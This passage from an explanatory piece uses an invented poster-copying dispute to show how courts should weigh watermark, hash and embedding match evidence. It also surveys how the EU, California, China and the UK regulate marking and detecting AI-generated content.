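Ordinary mistakes also limit the strength of a match. PCAST notes that in DNA analysis, human and technical failures may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches. Before allowing for such mistakes, a watermark detector that flags one in 450,000 unmarked texts by chance and finds 95 per cent of marked ones gives a likelihood ratio of about 430,000 for a detection. If errors such as somebody uploading the wrong file or the software swapping two results cause a false detection once in 1,000 checks, the ratio falls to about 950. The expert can reduce that risk by rerunning the check from the original file and comparing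 the hashes.

### Searching one output against a million works

The false positive rate describes a single comparison, but a search makes many. Suppose a rights holder compares one generated picture with a million works, using a method that makes 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons:

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 chance hits

If the true source is among the million and the method detects 90 per cent of copies, the search returns about 101 hits on average, and each has less than a 1 per cent chance of being the source. Each hit still has a likelihood ratio of 9,000, which would be very strong evidence if Marlow had accused the freelancer for other reasons and her expert had compared only her page with his picture.

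Statisticians have argued for years over whether searching a DNA database weakens a match. Stockmarr argued that it does, and Balding answered that the likelihood ratio keeps its weight. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) recounts the dispute and concludes that the answer depends on the numbers. A DNA profile with a likelihood ratio of about a trillion remains strong evidence even if the suspect was found by searching a million people. But if one comparison in 10,000 gives a false match, the same search produces so many coincidental matches that a hit alone proves little.

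Searches also tend to find the most misleading coincidences. The FBI's best-known fingerprint error began after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when a database search returned Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whose print was remarkably similar to the true source's. A search of a million pictures for Marlow's heron would likewise return the other herons that look most like it.

A lower false positive rate would help, but it is hard to prove. An expert who wants to expect only one chance hit in every 20 searches of a million works would need a rate of 1 in 20 million, and showing that with clean controls would take about 60 million comparisons. It is more practical to treat hits as leads and then look for other kinds of evidence, such as matching outlines or a record that the work was in the training data. The expert should report how many works she searched and how many hits she got, even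 if only one hit looks convincing.

### Two scores from the same picture

Suppose the hash and an embedding both flag the poster, each with a likelihood ratio of 90. Marlow's lawyer would be right to multiply them and claim a ratio of 8,100 only if the two methods made errors independently. But both analyze the same picture, so a pale background with a dark upright shape can cause false matches in both.

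The expert can measure the overlap by running both methods on every reference picture. In an invented example, each method flags 50 of the 5,000 unrelated heron pictures. If the mistakes were independent, both methods would flag the same picture less than once on average, but they both flag the same 30, or 0.6 per cent. If both also flag 85 per cent of the known copies, the combined ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.006, or about 140. The second method strengthens the evidence, but by far less than multiplying the separate ratios would suggest.

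Bite-mark experts had the same problem. Researchers who measured many sets of teeth found that tooth positions are correlated, and concluded that the frequencies of separate features should not be multiplied together.

Evidence from outside the picture is much more likely to be independent. If the freelancer's browser history shows that he opened Marlow's page the day before he started painting, a pale background can't explain that.

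### Likelihood ratios or fixed thresholds

So far, every flag has counted the same. Critics of fixed thresholds object that a score just inside the limit is weaker evidence than a perfect match, and that one bit shouldn't turn a match into a non-match. They would calculate a likelihood ratio for the score itself. The difference can be large. Here are Marlow's invented results again, split into two bands:

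| Bits that differ | Known copies, of 400 | Unrelated herons, of 5,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 300 | 3 | 1,250 |
| 8 to 10 | 40 | 12 | 42 |
| All flagged, 0 to 10 | 340 | 15 | 283 |

The poster differs from Marlow's page in 9 bits, so the ratio to report is about 42. An expert who reported only that the software declared a match, with a ratio of 283, would overstate the evidence almost sevenfold.

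The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended likelihood ratios in a 2015 guideline, and the National Academies cite commentators who want American examiners to use them instead of declaring an identification. Researchers are extending likelihood ratios to more complicated evidence. *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026), for example, combines neural networks with the probability calculation.

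The case for thresholds is mostly practical, because an opponent can check a false positive rate by counting flags, whereas a likelihood ratio depends on more choices. The ratio of 42 rests on 12 unrelated pictures, and chance variation in that count alone could put the ratio anywhere from about 24 to 80. The ratio also depends on which copies the expert made. If she had made only faint, heavily cropped copies, more of them would have scored between 8 and 10 bits and the ratio would have been higher.

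If no unrelated picture had scored in that band, she couldn't have calculated a ratio without further assumptions. DNA analysts have a similar difficulty, called the rare type match problem, when a profile doesn't appear in their database. Statisticians are still working on it, as *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) shows.

Courts have been wary of likelihood ratios based on weak data. In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal objected to a likelihood ratio for a shoeprint because the figures on how common the shoes were weren't reliable enough. PCAST doubted that many jurors would understand how their starting odds affect the result. It noted that some commentators would rather give jurors the detection rate and the false positive rate and let them weigh these with the other evidence.

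Marlow's expert should report the two rates at the fixed threshold, which are easy to check, and the ratio for the poster's own band, which keeps the jury from treating a borderline score as a perfect one. She should set the bands in the protocol, because an expert who draws them afterwards can choose whichever ratio suits her client. A validation study can also test the ratios. If they are sound, then in a fresh set of pictures, results with a ratio of about 40 should turn up about 40 times as often among known copies as among unrelated pictures.

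### What the expert's report must contain

Federal rules require experts to disclose their opinions and the basis for them. In criminal cases, a 2022 amendment to the rules calls for "a complete statement" of both, along with the expert's qualifications and a list of recent testimony. A measurement needs more detail than that if the other side is to check it. Marlow's expert should include:

- **The data.** Every disputed item, reference picture and known copy, with its source and cryptographic hash. If privacy or copyright prevents her from handing over a file, she should explain how the other side can inspect it.
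- **The code and its version.** This includes the scripts that cropped and straightened the pictures, because a small change there can move a score past the threshold.
- **The settings.** The threshold, the bands, the embedding model and any random seed, with the dated protocol that fixed them.
- **All runs, including failures.** Crashes, refusals, uncertain results, abandoned methods and runs that went against her client.
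- **Error rates with intervals.** Separate rates for each kind of edit, the counts behind them, and the formula for the intervals.
- **The limits.** Explanations that the test can't exclude, such as a common source, and ways in which the test pictures differ from the poster.
- **The vendor's undisclosed parts.** What she asked the vendor for, what it refused, and which of her conclusions depend on the missing information.

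The last item can decide whether a court hears the evidence. Software companies often claim trade secrets, and courts disagree about how much the other side may see. In 2022 New York's highest court upheld the use of results from TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixtures of DNA, although the defence had not seen its source code. A year earlier, a New Jersey appeals court had ordered access to the program's code, and the state later decided not to use the results. The National Academies tell judges to expect further requests, including for access to the program to try other inputs, records of earlier runs and the model's training data.

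If a company won't let Marlow's expert test its watermark detector on enough items, she should describe the published error rate as the company's own figure.

The wording of the conclusion needs as much care as the numbers. Marlow's expert might write:

> The software flagged the poster, with a score close to the limit. It also flagged 15 of 5,000 heron pictures by artists who had not seen Ms Marlow's book, and 340 of 400 copies I made of her page. Scores as close to the limit as this one were about 40 times as common among the copies as among the independent pictures. The true figure could be as low as 24 or as high as 80. I can't say how probable it is that the freelancer copied the page, because that depends on other evidence.

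She avoids the word "match", which PCAST and the National Academies distrust because jurors may take it to mean that two items certainly share a source. But careful wording may not be enough. In a 2020 study of testimony about firearms, mock jurors reached much the same conclusions whether the expert used strong or modest language. Giving jurors the counts at least corrects the assumption that mistakes happen once in a million.

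### Questions in cross-examination

The shop's lawyer will look for gaps between the report and what the expert did. The expert can prepare by attaching a record for each question she expects.

| Likely question | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Did you choose a limit of 10 bits because the poster scored 9? | The dated protocol that she sent to the shop's lawyer before the comparison |
| How many other methods did you try first? | The full log of runs, including the abandoned ones |
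| How often does your software flag a heron by someone who never saw this book? | The validation results, with the 15 false matches printed side by side with Marlow's page |
| You tested clean files. Isn't this a photograph of a poster? | Separate error rates for test pictures that she had printed and photographed |
| Did you know which pictures were copies when you tested them? | The colleague's key, with the time at which they opened it |
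| Who cut the heron out of the photograph? | The assistant's notes, and the cut-out with its hash and date |
| Couldn't both artists have worked from the same stock photograph? | The section on limits, and the log of her search for such a photograph |
| Did you find my client by searching a database? | The search log, with the number of works and all the hits |
| Can anyone repeat your result? | The code, version, settings and file hashes |
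| What has the vendor not told you? | Her written requests and the vendor's replies |
| Are you certain that he copied it? | The paragraph that gives the ratio and leaves the starting odds to the jury |

The lawyer may also ask how often the expert has been wrong in earlier cases. The expert probably has no reliable record, because courts seldom learn the true answer independently of the evidence. She should say that she doesn't know, then give her results on tests where somebody else held the answers.

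## What regulators require of marking and matching systems

Regulators judge a whole system rather than a single item, so they look at average performance, the company's test records and, for some systems, how often a person checks the results. A company can satisfy a regulator on all of these even if its detector is unreliable for the item before a court.

Suppose an inspection measured a 97 per cent detection rate across 9,000 lightly compressed files and 1,000 photographs of prints (these figures are invented). The detector could have found the mark in 8,955 of the files (99.5 per cent) but only 745 of the photographs (74.5 per cent). The regulator may reasonably accept the overall rate, because most copies in circulation are files. But if Marlow has only a photograph of the poster, her judge needs the rate for photographs.

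### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the systems' audio, image, video and text outputs in a machine-readable format. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

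In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains the four adjectives:

- Effective: the company can detect its own marks, and people can use the result to recognise AI content.
- Reliable: the detector accurately separates the company's AI content from other content under normal conditions.
- Robust: it still does so after common alterations and deliberate attacks.
- Interoperable: marks and detectors from different companies work together.

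Reliability and robustness therefore depend on a detection rate and a false positive rate, measured before and after editing. The phrase "technically feasible" limits all four duties. A company doesn't have to use a technique that isn't yet on the market, but it can't cite a lack of resources as a reason for not using one that is.

The guidelines exempt some AI edits from marking, including spellchecking, translation, minor colour correction and background removal. If the freelancer painted the heron himself and used AI only to delete the background, his file could lawfully have no mark, but if AI added the heron, the company would have to mark the picture.

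The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July, gave companies with older generators a few extra months to start marking their output. Whether a company had to mark a picture now depends on when its system made the picture and when the system went on the market.

| When AI made the content | Duty to mark it under Article 50(2) |
|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2026 | None, and companies don't have to add marks later |
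| From 2 August to 1 December 2026 | Only if the system went on the market on or after 2 August |
| From 2 December 2026 | All systems that Article 50(2) covers |

### No pass mark in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published in June, turns the four adjectives into practical steps for companies. Signing is voluntary. Faegre Drinker's *Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept the Code as a way to show compliance, but authorities can still investigate companies that sign. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and the Commission wants them to compare their own measures with the Code's. Anthropic signed and began marking Claude's output worldwide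 in August (Stanciuc, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, 2026). An American court may therefore see marks that a company added because of European rules.

For images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs, signatories to the Code must generally use both a signed record of origin and an invisible watermark, because its drafters concluded that neither is good enough alone. Plain text can't carry a record, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens needs neither, because current methods can't mark it with even basic reliability. Signatories may also keep fingerprints or logs of their outputs, but can't rely on those alone.

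The Code requires signatories to demonstrate "low error rates" but sets no maximum false positive rate or minimum detection rate. It expressly sets no numerical measure for effectiveness, and companies may instead ask panels of people whether they understand the detector's results. The figures it does contain concern other matters, such as the 200-token minimum and the million monthly users below which a company may charge for heavy use of its detector. The glossary defines an error rate as the probability that a detector misclassifies content *as* AI-generated. This definition leaves out missed marks, although the rules on reliability clearly require companies to measure those too.

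The Commission's AI Office may later endorse common benchmarks. Until then, companies test their systems against internal ones. According to HSF Kramer's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content under the EU AI Act* (2026), an earlier draft would have required companies that wanted to use other techniques to show, with independently verified benchmarks, that their methods worked as well. The final Code accepts documented internal tests for now, subject to review by the authorities. Creatives Unite's *The EU is drafting rules to identify AI-generated content* describes a first draft that would also have required detectors to return confidence scores. The final Code doesn't require them.

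The rules on how to test are more demanding. Companies must measure errors on marked and unmarked content of varied length, size and subject, as far as possible with data they didn't use in development. They must repeat the measurements after cropping, compression, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning. A signatory whose generator made the poster should therefore have error rates for printed copies, which Marlow's expert would struggle to measure herself.

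Getting those rates may be difficult. Companies must give their compliance documents to the authorities on a reasoned request, but the authorities must protect trade secrets, so Marlow would probably have to ask the company for the rates in discovery. For systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, the AI Office can order access, inspect premises and appoint outside auditors. It must publish the main content of any decision that a company broke the rules, so a lawyer may eventually be able to cite an official finding about a detector.

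Two other duties would help an expert. Signatories must give independent researchers and research institutions, among others, free use of their detectors with no limit on requests. The Code doesn't mention expert witnesses, but one who works at a university might qualify, and could then test all 5,000 unrelated heron pictures. Signatories must also let users download a signed result that contains a hash of the file, an identifier for the detector and the time. That would let the expert prove which file she tested, though the result need not include a score, a threshold or an error rate. She must keep the file herself, because the company has to delete its copy immediately.

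By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They could do this with a shared detector, a common way to send a file to every company's detector, or a public marker in the content that identifies which detector to use. An expert who doesn't know which generator to suspect would then not have to try each company's website. She should still report how many detectors checked the file, since each one adds a chance of a false positive.

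### California's detection tools

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) applies to companies whose AI generators have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state. It covers images, video and audio, but not text. An amendment, AB 853, moved its start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply.

Each company must offer a free public tool for checking whether its system made or altered a file, and must put a hidden disclosure in its output that the tool can detect. The disclosure has to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. The law doesn't define "extraordinarily difficult" or set a maximum error rate for the tool.

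SB 942 requires more detail in the hidden disclosure, which would help someone like Marlow. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must identify the company, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier for the item. The EU's Code only encourages companies to record most of these. Marlow's lawyer could use the identifier to ask the company which account made the poster, although the public tool must not reveal personal information. Marlow can't sue under the Act herself, because only public lawyers such as the state's attorney general can enforce it. The penalty is $5,000 per violation per day.

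AB 853 also extends the law to other businesses. From January 2027, large online platforms must tell users when a file contains provenance data in a recognised format, and must not knowingly remove that data. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users add such data to what they record. If platforms comply, fewer files will lose their provenance data in transit, so its absence will be slightly more informative.

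### China's labels and degrees of suspicion

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, along with a mandatory national standard for the format of the labels. Companies must add visible or audible labels to much AI-generated content, and hidden labels to the file's metadata. The hidden label identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the company's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, and a screenshot of the content doesn't keep the metadata.

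Platforms have to check files for these hidden labels and tell readers what they find, in one of three ways:

| What the platform finds | What it tells readers |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | The content is AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated |

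This is more informative than a single "AI" badge, but the wording doesn't correspond to measured probabilities. A platform could label a hand-painted heron "suspected" because its classifier has a high false positive rate. If the shop had sold its posters on a Chinese platform, Marlow's lawyer would need to find out what evidence led to the label before relying on it.

A user can also ask for content without a visible label, and the company may provide it if the user accepts responsibility for labelling. The company must then keep a log for at least six months. For a lawyer in China, that log might be better evidence than the label, but she would have to request it before the company deletes it.

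### Hash matching in the UK

Britain has no general marking duty like the EU's. In May 2026, however, its online safety regulator, Ofcom, announced in *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026) that its codes of practice would recommend hash matching to certain services for finding known intimate images shared without consent. Under the Online Safety Act, a service that follows the measures in a code counts as meeting the related duties. Ofcom's codes therefore have more legal force than the EU's Code, whose signatories still have to satisfy Article 50.

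Ofcom wants these services to use a database of hashes at least as good as that of StopNCII.org, the leading outside provider. People who fear that someone will share an intimate picture of them can create its hash on their own device and send StopNCII only the hash. This protects their privacy but leaves the hash unverified, because nobody at the database has seen the picture to confirm that it is intimate. Someone could submit the hash of a news photograph by mistake or to get the photograph taken down.

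A technically perfect match to an unverified hash can still lead a service to remove an innocent picture. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) deals with this risk through human review. When an upload matches an unverified hash for the first time, a moderator may need to check whether the picture is intimate, unless the service has other software for that.

Services should also review more matches when they tune a perceptual hash to favour recall (the detection rate). To see why, suppose that people upload 10 million innocent pictures and 100 known abusive ones in a day.

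| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive pictures detected | 80 | 95 |
| Innocent pictures flagged | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 11% | 91% |

The loose threshold finds 15 more abusive pictures, but without human review it would also remove 1,000 innocent ones. Its false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 might still sound excellent in a report to a regulator. With review, moderators would have to look at 1,095 pictures instead of 90, a modest amount of extra work to find the other 15.

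Ofcom doesn't set the percentage of matches that services must review. Services must weigh their confidence in the software, the harm to the person in the picture, and the harm to the uploader if the match is wrong, including lost income and how quickly they can reverse the decision. If a service has good reason to trust its matches and review would delay removal, Ofcom may accept less review. A criminal court would instead demand more scrutiny of a serious accusation, because it can't give back years in prison the way a service can restore a wrongly removed picture.

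The guidance also calls for documented evidence of performance and for checks on what the software missed. At the strict threshold, 20 abusive pictures remain among about 10 million, so a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 2 per cent chance of including one. Ofcom therefore suggests using complaints, user reports and stratified sampling, in which reviewers look at chosen groups of uploads separately. Services can find more misses this way but can't calculate an overall detection rate from complaints alone, because complaints leave out missed pictures that no user has seen.

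### Duties that are hard to measure

Regulators can easily check some of these duties. An inspector can generate a thousand pictures and count how many have a signed record, or confirm that a public detector exists and is free. Robustness is harder to check because the result depends on which edits the inspector chooses and how severe they are. The EU's Code requires marks to survive cropping as far as feasible, but a detector that handles a 10 per cent crop may fail when someone removes half the picture, as Meta's often did.

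"Extraordinarily difficult to remove" is even harder to test because it depends on the skill of the person trying. A regulator could measure this by giving skilled testers a fixed budget and reporting how many marks they removed, how many hours it took, and how much they damaged the picture. Even a good result would go out of date when someone published a better removal tool.

All four jurisdictions leave most of the measuring to companies, which know their systems best but can choose the tests. A company that tests its system mainly on mild edits will report better figures than a more careful competitor, and without a common test a regulator may not notice the difference.

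### "Symbolic compliance" and the case against fixed thresholds

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday argued in 2025 that watermarking without enforceable standards is only "symbolic compliance", according to Tamim and Khan. A company can satisfy the letter of a law by adding a mark and publishing a detector, even if the mark rarely survives ordinary use. They called for combining technical requirements, independent audits and enforcement. In their own small experiment, paraphrasing removed an open-source version of Google's text watermark in four of five cases.

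Tamim and Khan's larger test is a poor match for the laws they criticise, though they believe it confirms the argument. Their texts had 50 tokens, well below the length at which the EU's Code requires a watermark, and California's law doesn't cover text. WaterPark's results, which cover some longer texts, support the argument better. In its tests, the SynthID-Text detector found about half of the marked texts after moderate paraphrasing, which the Code lists among the ordinary changes a mark should survive. Nobody outside the company and the authorities can tell whether a detector that misses half of such texts complies, because compliance depends on what was feasible.

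The Code's drafters defend its flexibility by arguing that the technology is changing quickly. They expect the 200-token minimum to fall as methods improve. A detection rate written into law in 2026 might be too lenient by 2028, or impossible to reach for sparse drawings and predictable text. Companies might also tune their systems to the official test and neglect everything else.

This is a good reason not to put a pass mark in legislation, but regulators could still require every company to run the same test. The AI Office could fix the false positive rate, the list of edits, their severity and the number of samples, make companies publish their detection rates, and update the test each year. Experts could then cite comparable figures in court, even if no company ever failed. Ofcom's standard for databases avoids a fixed pass mark by requiring a service to match or beat the leading database,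 so the requirement rises whenever that database improves.

### Whether a compliant mark is proof in court

A mark that complies with the law doesn't automatically prove anything. Signing the EU's Code isn't conclusive evidence that a company has met Article 50, and it is even weaker evidence that a detector is right about one poster. Under Rule 702, Marlow would still have to show that the detector works reliably on items like hers. The company's compliance tests could help her do so, especially those on printed copies. The Code could also give a judge some evidence of controlling standards, one of the Daubert factors, but that evidence would be weak because the Code prescribes what to test, not what result is good enough.

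Under the European Commission's guidelines, a mark or label should not affect a decision on whether content is illegal under other laws, including copyright law. Marlow can still use a mark to contradict the freelancer's account of how he made the picture, but the shop can't defend the poster by pointing to its AI label. The guidelines also treat marks as information about how a system made something, not about who used it, and companies shouldn't process information about the creator for marking. A European mark therefore probably won't lead her to the freelancer without other records.

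Compliance with the new laws could make a missing mark stronger evidence against AI origin. In the rough figures used earlier, a missing mark lowered the odds of AI origin by only about a quarter, largely because 30 per cent of AI-made posters came from systems with readable marks. If the laws raised that share to 90 per cent, and 80 per cent of marks still survived, the detector would find marks in 72 per cent of AI-made posters, and a missing mark would lower the odds by nearly three quarters.

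That calculation assumes that the freelancer chose his generator without thinking about marks. Someone hiding AI use could choose a generator that doesn't comply with the law, or run an open-weight model at home with the watermark switched off. The EU doesn't exempt open-source systems, but enforcing the rule against copies on private computers would be very difficult. Marlow also can't use these laws to explain the missing mark if the shop was already selling the poster before 2 August 2026, because neither Article 50 nor SB 942 required anyone to mark it.
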